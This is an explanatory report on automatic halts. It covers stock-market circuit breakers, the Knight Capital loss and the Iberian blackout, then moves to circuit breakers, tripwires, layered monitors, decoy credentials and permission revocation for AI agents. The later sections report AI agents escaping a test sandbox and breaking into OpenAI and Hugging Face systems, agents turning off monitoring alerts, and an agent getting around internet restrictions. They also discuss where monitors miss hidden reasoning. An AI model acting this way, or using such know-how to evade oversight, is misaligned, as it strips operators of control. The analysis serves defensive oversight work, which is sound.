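In a 1994 model, Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed that traders facing a possible halt may trade earlier, which makes prices more variable and the halt more likely. A more recent model by Hui Chen and colleagues, in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, also predicts higher volatility near the threshold.

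The magnet effect, the pull of a limit on prices approaching it, is hard to measure because a market that has fallen 6% usually has some other reason to keep falling. In a 2003 study of price limits on the Taiwan Stock Exchange, David Cho and colleagues found that prices accelerated towards the upper limit, but found only weak evidence that they did so towards the lower one. This makes it harder to explain panics by the magnet effect, since prices fall in a panic. David Abad and Roberto Pascual found no magnet effect in Spain, where reaching a limit led to a short auction.

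These results are compatible if the strength of the pull depends on what traders stand to lose. A seller loses little by waiting a few minutes for an auction, but a market closure can leave them unable to sell until the next day. We can't tell from China's four halts in one week how much of the selling the breaker caused, but they are a good reason not to set the threshold for a long halt just beyond the threshold for a short one.

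### March 2020

Before the pandemic, the American market-wide circuit breaker had stopped trading only once, in October 1997. It then stopped trading on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020. Moomoo's *What is Circuit Breakers?* records that all four were Level 1 halts. Three came within minutes of the opening, including the one on 16 March, which came almost immediately.

The halts were more successful at keeping trading orderly, which is a circuit breaker's purpose, than at stopping the fall in prices. Trading resumed after each halt, the market never reached Level 2, and a working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. The S&P 500 still ended 16 March down about 12%, close to the Level 2 threshold, but prices had good reason to fall because governments were closing much of the world economy. The evidence that the halts calmed the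 market is weaker than the evidence that the mechanism worked, because nobody can observe the same four days without the halts.

Exchanges have since changed the order in which trading resumes. Under rules in effect since October 2020, S&P 500 futures reopen ten minutes after a market-wide halt begins, according to CME Group's *S&P 500 Price Limits*. Stocks stay halted for 15 minutes, so traders can see a new price for the whole index five minutes before stocks reopen.

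### Knight Capital, where nothing tripped

Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, measured a quantity and had set a threshold for it, but had not connected them to anything that could halt its trading. Before the market opened on 1 August 2012, staff had installed new software on seven of the eight servers that sent out orders. The eighth still held an old, disused function, which the new orders activated. That server kept buying and selling without registering that it had already filled customers' requests.

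According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, Knight made more than four million trades in about 45 minutes and ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning. It lost more than $460 million. The account that collected the trades had a $2 million limit, but enforcing it depended on a person watching a screen. At the average pace that morning, the positions would have passed $2 million in about one second.

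Staff made the problem worse when they tried to fix it by removing the new software from the seven healthy servers, which then malfunctioned like the eighth. An automatic stop would have given them time to find the cause without losing about $10 million a minute. Market-wide breakers did not help because they respond to moves in the whole market, and the S&P 500 barely moved. They can easily miss ruinous losses at a single firm.

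### Load shedding and the Iberian blackout

Power grids also use automatic halts, which cut off some customers to keep electricity flowing to the rest. Generators on a connected grid turn in step, and their speed sets the frequency of the current, normally 50 hertz in Europe. When demand exceeds generation, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. If it falls far enough, power stations start disconnecting to protect their machinery, which worsens the shortage.

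Automatic load shedding interrupts this loop. Automatic switches called relays measure the grid's frequency and disconnect a block of customers each time it falls below another threshold. A grid that needs 30 gigawatts and has only 27 can recover if the relays quickly remove 10% of demand. Spain also disconnects the pumps that move water uphill for storage, since they use a lot of power and the pumping can be delayed.

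On 28 April 2025, automatic load-shedding schemes activated in Spain and Portugal, but both countries still lost power. A panel of 49 experts concluded in its final report, published in March 2026, that the schemes had worked as designed, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Their designers had prepared for falling frequency, but this collapse began with rising voltage.

Voltage depends on reactive power, a part of the electrical flow that moves back and forth between pieces of equipment without delivering any net energy. Equipment that absorbs reactive power pulls the voltage down. Many Spanish solar and wind plants absorbed it in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was doing. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, give the formula for the ratio of reactive power to output, where pf is the plant's power factor:

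Q / P = tan(arccos(pf))

At a power factor of 0.98, the ratio of reactive to active power is about 0.203. When large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts in the minute before the collapse, the grid therefore lost about 100 megavars of reactive power absorption, and the voltage rose.

At 12:32:57, protective equipment disconnected a transformer near Granada because of high voltage. That removed 355 megawatts of generation and 165 megavars of reactive power absorption. The voltage rose, which caused other plants to disconnect, and each disconnection raised it further. About 19 seconds later, another 727 megawatts of generation disconnected near Badajoz, followed almost immediately by 928 megawatts across several provinces. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, shows that at 12:33:19 the frequency was dropping and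 Spain and Portugal were falling out of step with the rest of Europe.

Load shedding began after most of this had happened. It was also a poor remedy for high voltage, because disconnecting customers reduces the current in power lines, which then absorb less reactive power, and this can raise the voltage. Albustami and Taha list the disconnection of customers and pumps among the causes of the voltage rise in the final minute. Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain* reports that the Spanish government's investigators also thought load shedding might have contributed. It is unlikely to have been decisive, because the expert panel found that overvoltage was widespread before load shedding started. The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), maintained that load shedding had activated correctly on the transmission grid, but had too little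 information to judge what happened on local networks.

Spain had large coils, called shunt reactors, that could have lowered the voltage by absorbing reactive power, but operators had to connect them by hand. About 58% of their capacity was in use at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest. The panel recommended automating the reactors and updating the emergency plans to include a response to fast voltage changes. Its simulations indicated that more inertia, the resistance of heavy spinning machinery to changes in speed, would not have kept the Spanish and Portuguese grids synchronized with the rest of Europe.

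*INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026) reproduces a passage explaining that Spanish voltage was more than 10% above its reference value for 16 seconds. Under the rules for classifying incidents, a voltage violation counts only after 30 seconds, so Spain recorded a blackout without an official overvoltage incident before it. The 30-second delay keeps brief, harmless spikes off the record, but an automatic safeguard with the same delay would have acted too late.

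One automatic halt did contain the damage. At 12:33:21, protective equipment cut the alternating-current lines between Spain and France. Spain and Portugal lost power, but ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* reports no significant disturbance in the rest of the European system. The cut mattered because the voltage problem had by then become a frequency problem. *Rethinking the green power grid for stability, not just for climate* (2026), a study of the blackout, explains that voltage problems tend to stay local while frequency problems spread through the whole connected grid.

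Restoring power in Spain took until about 4 a.m. the next day. Engineers tried to restart several regions from their own power stations, but in places such as Galicia the attempts failed and they had to bring in power from neighbouring areas. The panel wants clear rules for reconnecting small solar installations, because adding too many too early can bring down a newly restarted, fragile section of grid. Operators need something like the half-open state, in which they add a little at a time and check the grid after each addition.

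### When a local halt moves the load

Each plant that disconnected in Spain did so under a rule meant to protect its own equipment. Some had thresholds lower than the regulations allowed, or disconnected instantly when they should have waited for a brief spike to pass. But even a correctly set local breaker can harm neighbouring systems if the work it cuts off shifts to them.

A simple calculation shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose N identical systems each run at a fraction u of their capacity, and k of them halt. If the survivors take over all the work, each must run at

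uN / (N − k)

If k of N equal data centres halt, and each was running at a fraction u of its capacity, the others can take on the load only if k is no greater than N(1 − u). Ten data centres running at 80% can lose two, which leaves the other eight full. If a breaker halts a third to protect it, the load on the remaining seven rises to 114% of their capacity, and their own breakers start to shut them down too.

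Spare capacity lets the group survive more halts, but it costs money every day. Load shedding instead drops some of the demand so that the rest of the group doesn't have to meet it. Exchanges did something similar when they agreed to pause a stock everywhere at once, which stopped sellers from moving to another exchange. A company faces the same choice when its AI agents lose their main model. It can send all their requests to a second provider, as the first provider's other customers will be doing, or it can drop some requests that it selected beforehand.

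### Breakers for AI agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, proposes circuit breakers for large networks of AI agents that trade services and delegate work to one another. The agents would operate in a controlled market, where automated monitoring would look for warning signs such as a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of resources, or agents creating new tools at an unusual rate.

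The response would come in tiers. The mildest measures would target particular fast-moving agents or parts of the market, raising transaction costs or imposing rate limits, which cap how many requests an agent can make in a given time. The most severe would pause all non-essential agent activity across the system. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest quarantining agents whose capabilities jump suddenly and switching off especially risky functions, such as tools that let agents modify themselves.

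Their reopening rule differs from the one in stock markets. A halt would automatically send the anomaly for analysis, and full operation could resume only after someone or something had classified it and, if necessary, contained it. This keeps a system from restarting into the same fault just because a timer ran out. However, the rule depends heavily on the analysts. In a war they may be dealing with many anomalies at once, and the pressure to label one as harmless will grow the longer a useful service stays down.

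Some of these parts have long track records outside AI. Rate limits and software breakers are routine in ordinary computing, and financial exchanges have tested short pauses and wider halts in real crises. But nobody has decades of data showing what level of traffic between AI agents is dangerous enough to trigger a halt. Tomašev and colleagues describe their framework as meant for a future, large-scale network of agents, so neither a full pause of such a network nor the restart afterward has been tested.

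The choice of signals is the most doubtful part. Transaction counts could catch something like Knight's runaway orders, but they would probably miss thousands of agents making the same mistake at a normal pace, such as rejecting valid insurance claims after a false report about a flood. Like load shedding in Spain, the breaker would then be working correctly but measuring the wrong thing. It could also trip falsely, because a real disaster could triple legitimate traffic within minutes, or an enemy might create the traffic to make a country halt its own agents. Limiting the fastest agents first reduces the harm from false trips, since most of the network keeps running while people investigate.

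Agents might also respond to the breaker itself. A trading or purchasing agent that can predict a halt has the same reason as a person to act before it, and can do so much faster. Tomašev and colleagues would withhold details of the monitoring systems from agents to stop them gaming the rules. Hiding the exact threshold should weaken the magnet effect, although agents may infer it from earlier halts. Operators could still announce that the breaker exists and works, which would preserve any deterrent effect on systems that might otherwise misbehave.

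Someone must also have the authority to call a pause and the means to make it reach every agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026), a framework for the Australian government, sorts deployments by how much governance the agents share. When one organisation governs all the agents, it can act on the whole system alone. When several organisations deploy agents in a shared environment, none of them can do this, so they rely on agreed rules. In open environments, such as the public internet, no central authority governs the agents.

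A company can already install rate limits and a full stop on its own agents. Members of a shared marketplace would need to agree beforehand on who declares a pause and which activity counts as essential. Essential activity is hard to identify because a hospital's ordering agent may depend on a supplier's agent that nobody thought to exempt. On the open internet, a company that halts its own agents can't halt the ones they were dealing with, which may switch to other agents that are still running.

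## Tripwires that detect anomalies and trigger a cut in AI permissions

Circuit breakers measure totals, so they will probably miss a single agent doing something it should never do. A tripwire can monitor each agent separately and cut the permissions of only the agent that sets it off.

A tripwire needs software to record what an AI agent does, a rule or another AI model to check whether the record warrants an alarm, and a person or program to act on the alarm. In two incidents at OpenAI in 2026, alarms sounded early, but people took hours in one case and weeks in the other to stop the agents.

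### What a tripwire can watch

Possible signals range from simple counts to another AI model's assessment of an agent's reasoning. Most of these signals can also have harmless causes, and there are more such causes during a disaster.

| Signal | Why it is suspicious | Innocent cause in a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of actions | A runaway agent often works much faster than usual | There are more orders, messages and repairs to handle |
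| Refused requests | The agent keeps trying things it has no permission to do | Staff give agents new jobs before updating their permissions |
| Use of a decoy credential | Nobody has a legitimate reason to use a planted password | The agent's own password stops working, so it tries another |
| Contact between agents that should be separate | They may be coordinating | Staff move work between teams in a hurry |
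| A monitor's reading of the agent's reasoning | The agent writes that it plans to get around a rule | The agent is working out whether an emergency exception applies |

Ordinary software can count an agent's actions, refusals and contacts, but judging its reasoning takes another AI model. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and a monitor can search it for plans to break a rule. However, research by scientists at Anthropic and elsewhere has found that this text does not always reflect a model's real motives, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki said the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions in the chain of thought. Finding a worrying passage is therefore good evidence of a problem, but finding nothing is only weak evidence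 that there is no problem.

OpenAI's own monitor works in layers because careful reading takes a lot of compute. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes small classifiers, called activation probes, that look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. They are tuned to miss as little as possible, even if that causes some false alarms. An AI reviewer then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. Training runs of the most advanced models skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer. Diario TI's *OpenAI* adds that for sensitive work, a further layer compares the transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert a person. This check is useful because network records show what an agent did even if its written reasoning is misleading.

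Layers reduce false alarms but let more real problems through. Suppose the probes wrongly flag 2% of honest agents in an hour and the reviewer clears 95% of those. Only 0.1% of honest agents then remain under suspicion. But if the probes and the reviewer each catch 90% of misbehaving agents, and their misses are independent, together they catch only 81%. To find out what the probes miss, OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity they did not flag. If the reviewer found three problems in such a sample, the probes would probably have missed about 60 in total.

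According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to generate their output.

An agent that can access its monitor may also be able to disable it. Ghaffary (2026), in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*, reports that OpenAI agents did this to an internal monitoring system while working on two coding tasks. A tripwire and its logs therefore belong where the agents cannot change them.

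### Ten thousand agents on an ordinary day

Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents, and each honest agent has a 0.1% chance of setting off a false alarm in any hour. The company should expect

10,000 × 0.001 = 10

false alarms an hour. If each takes ten minutes to check, two people can just about keep up.

Most of what they check will be harmless. Say that one agent an hour really does misbehave, and that the tripwire catches 90% of such cases. There are then 0.9 real alarms an hour on average and 10 false ones, so the chance p that any given alarm is real is 0.9/10.9, or about 8%. Whether that justifies a cut depends on what is at stake. If H is the harm from leaving a misbehaving agent alone and C is the cost of cutting off an honest one, a cut is worthwhile when

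pH > (1 − p)C

At 8%, H has to be at least 11 times C. An agent that makes large payments would easily meet this condition, but one that books meeting rooms might not. A company can therefore sensibly set a low threshold for some agents and a high one for others.

The number of alarms in an hour can reveal a problem that no single alarm would. If false alarms are independent, there will usually be between 7 and 13 an hour, and there will be 25 or more only about once every 2.4 years. So 25 alarms in an hour are a strong sign that something is affecting many agents at once, such as a faulty update to their shared model. The company then has reason to suspect the other 9,975 agents too, because they run the same model. It might stop the whole fleet from making payments until somebody finds the cause. The cause may still be harmless, such as a new version of the accounting software that rejects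 requests it used to accept.

OpenAI does something similar when training models. According to its *How we measure alignment*, the company tracks how flags for misbehaviour change during a training run, which helps it decide whether to continue or modify the run.

### The same fleet in a flood

Now a flood hits the region. Hospital agents order far more supplies than usual, and agents at the power company contact repair crews they have never dealt with. If this makes 5% of honest agents look unusual in an hour, 500 alarms sound even though no agent is misaligned. Checking them takes 83 hours of work, and the next hour may bring 500 more. A rule that freezes all payments at 25 alarms would block payments for pumps and emergency shelter.

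If there are still 0.9 real alarms an hour, the chance that a given alarm is real also falls, from 8% to about 0.2%, and H has to be more than 550 times C to justify a full cut. C has probably risen too, since honest agents are more useful in a flood. But the number of misbehaving agents could rise steeply if Christiano is right that a crisis can make misbehaviour more attractive to AI systems. Raising the fleet-wide threshold from 25 to 700 would prevent most false trips, but 100 misbehaving agents could then hide among the 500 honest ones.

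### Baselines for a crisis

The obvious remedy is a separate baseline for emergencies, which a company could build from exercises and records of earlier disasters. No such baseline seems to have been published for AI agents, which have not yet been through many disasters, and early ones would be imprecise. If between 3% and 7% of 10,000 honest agents could look unusual in a flood, the company should expect 300 to 700 alarms, and it could learn very little from 100 extra ones.

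A company could instead compare each agent with others doing the same job in the same area at the same time. If every hospital's agent has tripled its orders, the increase is normal that day, but an agent that has started paying an unknown supplier abroad stands out. This method adapts to a new kind of disaster without much preparation. But it fails in the case that matters most here, when all the agents go wrong in the same way, because each of them looks normal beside the others.

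Requiring two different signals before an alarm sounds would reduce false alarms if the signals were independent. If 5% of 10,000 honest agents showed each signal, only 0.25%, or 25 agents, would show both. But the flood causes both signals, just as a shared cause can disable two redundant pumps. If the same agents show both, there are still 500 false alarms.

The emergency baseline tolerates more than the ordinary one, so an attacker or a misbehaving agent could easily get past the tripwire by switching it on. People should decide when it applies, or it should be triggered by a source of information that the agents cannot influence.

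### Planted credentials

Some signals depend much less on knowing what normal activity looks like. A flood gives a hospital's AI agent good reasons to order more blood, but hardly any to log in with a fake password that security staff planted as bait. Security teams have long used such decoys to detect human intruders, on the principle that legitimate users never touch them.

*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) tested the principle on AI agents in November 2026, using small models and a mock service with made-up records. In one run, five agents attacked the service at the same time, each with its own identity. Three used a decoy credential, and the service revoked each one's access on first use, 39, 54 and 59 seconds after serving the bait. It then denied all 58 of their subsequent requests, including some that tried the decoy again minutes later. The other two agents kept their access.

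Most of that delay was the time the agents took to use the bait. In a separate test, an attacker holding a valid credential for the real service logged in to a decoy server. The real service refused the attacker's next request within about a third of a second after the login began, faster than any person could have read the alert. A legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests.

A decoy works only if the agent has a reason to use it. In an early trial, the agent ignored every decoy and took a genuine key that the service was leaking. Ghifiardi then closed the leak and, in some sessions, left a decoy in its place. The attacking agent obtained the records in all 20 sessions with the leak open and in none of the 40 with it closed, whether or not there was a decoy. Closing the leak therefore protected the records, while the decoy identified the attacker, which lost its access in 19 of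 the 20 sessions with a decoy.

In another run, the service also revoked the access of an agent doing legitimate work. The agent had the correct key in its instructions but came across the decoy and used that instead. Ghifiardi therefore advises operators to treat the use of a decoy as strong but inconclusive evidence, and to respond with limited, reversible cuts such as the study's 15-minute revocation.

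These results come from one laboratory, with models far smaller than the leading ones, and Ghifiardi ran each multi-agent attack only once. They show that decoys can catch AI agents and that innocent agents can fall for them too, but they are too limited to show how often either would happen in a real company. A more capable agent might recognise a decoy and avoid it, especially if it was waiting for a good moment to misbehave. A disaster could also make innocent agents more likely to fall for one. For example, if a flood disables the computers that check an agent's real password, the agent may try a spare password to finish its job.

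### Cutting the riskiest permissions first

A false alarm does less damage if the response to it is mild. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* identifies three factors that determine how closely an agent needs watching: the stakes of its actions, how easily someone can reverse them, and its affordances (what its design enables it to do, such as choosing its own tools or remembering earlier sessions). The same factors can determine which permissions to cut first. An agent that behaves suspiciously could immediately lose permission to move money and delete records. If the evidence grew stronger, it could lose its choice of tools. It could keep its ability to read files and draft documents for people to check until near the end.

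The inequality above shows why this helps. Suppose that removing payments and deletions prevents 80% of the harm a misbehaving agent could do, and causes 10% of the loss that completely cutting off an honest agent would cause. On an ordinary day, H then has to be only about 1.4 times C to justify the partial cut, compared with 11 times for a full cut. In the flood, it has to be about 70 times C, compared with more than 550. Operators can therefore make a partial cut on evidence that would be far too weak for a full one.

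Some agents, however, cannot do their job without their riskiest permission. Partnership on AI counts sending communications as an irreversible action, for example, but an agent that issues flood warnings has to send them. Instead of revoking the permission, the operator could have a person approve each message or limit how many the agent sends in an hour. Either would be slower than normal service but much better than sending no warnings.

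### Three weeks of alerts at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents undergoing internal cybersecurity tests at OpenAI escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Alerts had begun well before the break-in at Hugging Face.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes an alert from a cybersecurity monitoring tool on 27 June. On-call staff investigated, traced the activity to one of the tests, and advised that there was no need to stop the run. Their mistake was understandable, because the test measured how well agents could attack computer systems, so activity that looked like an attack had an innocent explanation. During a flood or a war, staff could find the same kind of explanation for almost anything an agent does.

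Another alert followed on 5 July, after a shared internal service failed. This time responders found evidence of a serious compromise. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and fixed the weaknesses they had found. The tests resumed on 7 July with the same models that had compromised the service. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know how significant the contact between the agents was.

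The break-in at Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. OpenAI investigated after a further internal alert on 19 July, and on 20 July its staff connected the two events and began to contain the agents. By 23 July they reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of models, but on 29 July they shut down one more version they had found still running.

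Some people at OpenAI had seen warning signs even earlier, in late May. OpenAI's shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says that some early signals "should" have triggered an earlier response. The full report says "could", as the LessWrong commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* points out. "Should" seems the better word for an alert that staff investigated two weeks before the break-in.

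OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not active during these tests, Diario TI reports, so the alerts came from more general security tools. The company later replayed the recorded activity with its new monitors on. They would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents' escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In an earlier replay of a small set of other incidents, OpenAI found that a new monitor caught considerably more misaligned actions, and the company rated every action the monitor missed as low severity.

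Replays are an easy way to check whether a tripwire would catch a known problem. They are less informative about unknown problems, because the engineers have already seen what went wrong. The alert of 27 June gave staff two weeks' warning, far more than 30 hours, and they decided that the run could continue, so a lack of warning was not the main difficulty in July.

### Pausing unless the alarm is false

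OpenAI has since changed what staff should do when they are unsure whether an alert is real. Under the procedure it announced on 18 August, the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity if they "cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive".

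On 27 June, staff looked for a reason to stop the run and found none. The new rule would have required them to have a reason to let it continue, so they would probably have paused it. However, staff who were certain that the test explained everything might still have called the alarm false.

Even when everyone follows the rule, an agent has some time to do damage. OpenAI is moving towards checking its most important training runs and its internal coding agents at least every 30 minutes, according to NDTV Profit. If the check, the alert and the decision each took a full half hour, an agent could misbehave for 90 minutes before anyone paused it.

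About a month after the announcement, on 20 September, an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions. DonanımHaber's *Durum ciddi* reports that the agent received a reply from outside at 9:50, the monitoring system raised a highest-priority alert 12 minutes later, at 10:02, and a person acknowledged it at 10:05. Under the August rule, the run should have paused by about 10:35 unless staff had shown the alert to be false. The run continued until someone stopped it by hand at 12:34.

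Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the run did not stop automatically as expected, which caused confusion about whether it should have stopped. An unreliable automatic stop can therefore be worse than none, because people may take its failure to act as a sign that nothing needs stopping. OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the gap was closed and tested its systems further.

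OpenAI is also working out which behaviours require escalation, how staff should respond at each level of severity, and who may pause a run or approve its restart. Deciding who may restart a run deserves as much care as deciding who may stop one, since the tests of 7 July resumed only two days after responders had found a serious compromise.

Monitoring software can also trigger a stop itself by sending an order directly to Control Room, the service OpenAI introduced in November for halting research jobs, according to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026). In its report on the July incident, OpenAI wrote that it was also working on a way to end tests automatically if paged staff do not respond within a short time. OpenAI has published no figures on stops caused by false alerts, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes, so it is unclear how often automatic stops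 would interrupt legitimate work.

OpenAI wrote its rule for research, where top-priority alarms should be rare and most work can wait. In the flood, two people who need ten minutes for each alarm could clear 12 an hour, so the rule would pause the other 488 agents in the fleet, nearly all of them honest and many of them working on the flood. If the telephone network failed, or the two people had to leave their homes, it would pause all 500. A company using such a rule in an emergency would do better to make the automatic response a partial cut and decide beforehand which agents' alarms its staff will check first.

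## Revoking permissions so that AI agents actually stop

When a person or a monitoring program decides to cut off an AI agent, shutting down the program that runs it may not be enough. The agent may already have placed jobs in other companies' queues, started sub-agents with their own credentials and set timers to go off the next day, all of which can continue without the original program. Operators therefore also need revocation, which means withdrawing a credential or permission so that other systems refuse later actions that rely on it. Revocation does not stop a job that another system has already accepted.

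### What a stopped agent leaves behind

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a case in which every sign suggests that an agent has stopped, but its work is about to go ahead. The paper's case is abstract, but something similar could happen in a hospital. A purchasing agent reserves 200 pumps with a supplier and queues a message asking a shared ordering agent to confirm the purchase. To stop the purchasing agent, staff then cancel its task and receive an acknowledgement. They revoke its token, a digital pass that other systems accept as proof of permission, and see its program exit. But the message is still in the queue, so the ordering agent picks it up and buys the pumps.

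Deleting the ordering agent as well would prevent the purchase, but the pharmacy has separate authority to use that agent and orders medicines through it. If the agent is left running, it might complete the purchasing agent's order under the pharmacy's permission. Zhu and Wang therefore trace each job back to its root, the original grant of authority that allows it. After a job's root is revoked, the ordering agent may continue the job only if another current root is sufficient to justify it, and the system must record the change of root.

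The usual signs that an agent has stopped each leave something open:

| Sign | What it establishes | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged cancellation | A service received the request and may have acted on it | Sub-tasks and prepared operations finish anyway |
| Program exit | One program has ended | Jobs, timers and credentials elsewhere keep working |
| Revoked token | The issuer no longer accepts that token | Other tokens derived from it, and jobs already accepted, remain active |
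| One provider reports no unfinished work | That provider had none when it checked | A message arrives from another provider |

A provider here is any company or service that carries out work for agents. Two providers can both truthfully report that they have nothing left to do, one just before sending a message and the other just before receiving it.

Zhu and Wang's procedure begins by retiring the root's current permission, so that nobody can issue new permissions under it. Each provider then installs a fence, a check at the last point before an action takes effect, which refuses anything that relies on the retired permission. The providers also account for work they accepted before their fences went up, and a program matches every message sent with a record of its receipt. There are three possible verdicts:

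- Stopped: every provider has its fence in place, and the records account for all the earlier work and messages.
- Not stopped: the records reveal a job, credential or message that could still lead to an action.
- Cannot tell: a provider has not answered, a fence may be missing, or the records conflict.

A timeout never counts as success. Some providers will be unreachable in a war, so "cannot tell" is a likely verdict. That verdict is still useful because staff can telephone the provider that has not answered. "Stopped" means only that agents can take no further actions under one root at the listed providers. It does not undo earlier actions, such as the hospital's purchase of pumps.

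In scripted tests, a late action got through in both runs that relied on cancellation alone. Retiring the permission without installing fences also let one through. The action was blocked in both runs with fences, in one where the system restarted midway, and in one where an outdated process tried to act. These results support the logic of the procedure, but the tests used no real outside providers, so they don't show that companies would adopt it. A provider that offers no way to query its work, install a fence or let permissions expire can never contribute to a "stopped" verdict.

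Leftover jobs can also cause trouble when operators restart a system. OpenAI describes an outage of about 30 minutes that began when a circuit breaker paused some scheduling work. During the pause, automated systems kept queueing changes to computing capacity based on outdated information. When the breaker released, all the changes ran at once and together took down several inference engines, the software that runs AI models. Operators of AI agents face the same risk if they restore an agent's permissions without first clearing or rechecking its queue.

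### How many actions get through

Between the decision to stop a group of agents and the moment when other systems start refusing their requests, the number of further actions is

actions after the decision = agents × actions per second × seconds until refusal takes effect

If a revocation takes 35 seconds to take effect, 1,000 agents that each take one action a second can take 35,000 actions in that time. That may be harmless if they are drafting documents, but could be ruinous if they are making payments. This figure excludes jobs that other systems have already accepted, and refusing the agents' requests faster does not reduce the number of those jobs.

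The formula counts only the time after the decision. If 1,000 agents worked at the same rate while staff spent 30 minutes deciding whether an alert was real, they would take another 1.8 million actions. Eliminating the 35-second delay would prevent only about 2% of the total actions. Eliminating it would help much more when a monitoring program sends the stop order itself within seconds.

Operators can also slow the agents down while they decide. If they limited each agent to one action a minute as soon as the alert sounded, the agents would take 30,000 actions in those 30 minutes instead of 1.8 million.

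### Looking up permission centrally

The most direct way to revoke permission is to record the decision in one place and make every other system check there. Control Room, the OpenAI service for halting research jobs, works this way. It covers every research job that draws output from a model, including training, evaluation and data processing, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. Raj describes the steps:

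1. A researcher starts a job, and the job's code requests a unique identifier from Control Room. If a model will act as an agent, the job must also have an approved safety case, an argument backed by evidence that it is safe enough to run.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends its identifier to an inference engine.
3. The engine checks whether Control Room still authorises that job.
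4. If a researcher or monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room records the job as terminated, and the engines refuse its later requests.

The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, a temporary store of recent answers that reduces the number of lookups. An engine that has just stored a job's status as authorised may keep using that answer for a short time after a stop order. OpenAI is working to reduce the delay to zero. It could shorten the life of the stored answers, which would increase the number of lookups, or send each stop order straight to the caches, which would work only if the caches received it.

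OpenAI put the check in the inference engines because its research code is spread across many projects and changes often. The engines have fewer, more uniform code paths, and every job needs an engine to get model output. A misbehaving job therefore cannot avoid a stop by ignoring instructions to shut down.

However, CIOL points out that the research process itself may keep running without further model output. If a model has already started a script that deletes files, the script could finish after Control Room has cut off the model. Stopping the script would take a separate control on the computer or the files. OpenAI has also not published independent tests of the 35-second limit under different operating conditions, so it is uncertain whether the limit would hold during a major outage.

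Control Room can revoke permission only at engines that use it. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, OpenAI continually checks for models running outside the system. The company's public services have separate controls for taking models down. Neither Control Room nor those controls would cover an agent running a downloadable model on somebody's own server.

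A central service is also a shared component that can fail. If Control Room goes down, the engines fail closed, refusing all requests until it recovers. The Insider reports that when OpenAI announced the system, this already applied to research on its most advanced models, and that the company planned to extend it to other research within days.

### Permissions that expire

A service can check a short-lived token without a central lookup, because the token carries an expiry time that the service can compare with its own clock. To stop an agent, the operator declines to renew its token. The agent can keep acting until the current token expires, which may take an hour with OAuth, a common standard for giving software access to other services. At one action a second each, 1,000 agents could take 3.6 million actions in that hour.

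Five-minute certificates, which work in a similar way, would lower the figure to 300,000. But each agent would need a new certificate every five minutes, so an outage at the issuer would soon stop honest agents too.

*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) proposes separating an agent's credential from the evidence that the agent still has permission. A controller sends its agents a heartbeat, a short signed message showing that the controller is still running and consents to their work. An agent must attach a recent heartbeat and its own signature to every request. The service receiving the request checks both signatures and refuses the request if the heartbeat is too old. For these checks, the service needs only its own clock and a previously stored copy of the controller's public key.

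To stop the agents, the operator stops the controller. No stop order has to reach the agents or the services they use. The longest time that an agent can continue is

W ≤ Wmax + Δh + ε

Here Wmax is the maximum age of a heartbeat that a service accepts, Δh is the interval between heartbeats, and ε is the largest difference between the controller's and the service's clocks. Deochake recommends sending a heartbeat every 10 seconds. With a maximum age of 30 seconds and accurate clocks, agents lose access within 40 seconds. The longest delay measured at these settings was 39.2 seconds.

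Deochake also tested five AI workers using the model GPT-4o-mini. After their controller stopped, workers with one-hour tokens made 175 more tool calls in the 44.7 seconds before the test ended. Workers with heartbeats made 48 calls over 11.9 seconds and then none, within the 20-second maximum set for the test. Both groups made about four calls a second, so nearly all of the difference came from how long their calls were accepted. At that rate, the workers with tokens would have made about 14,000 calls in an hour.

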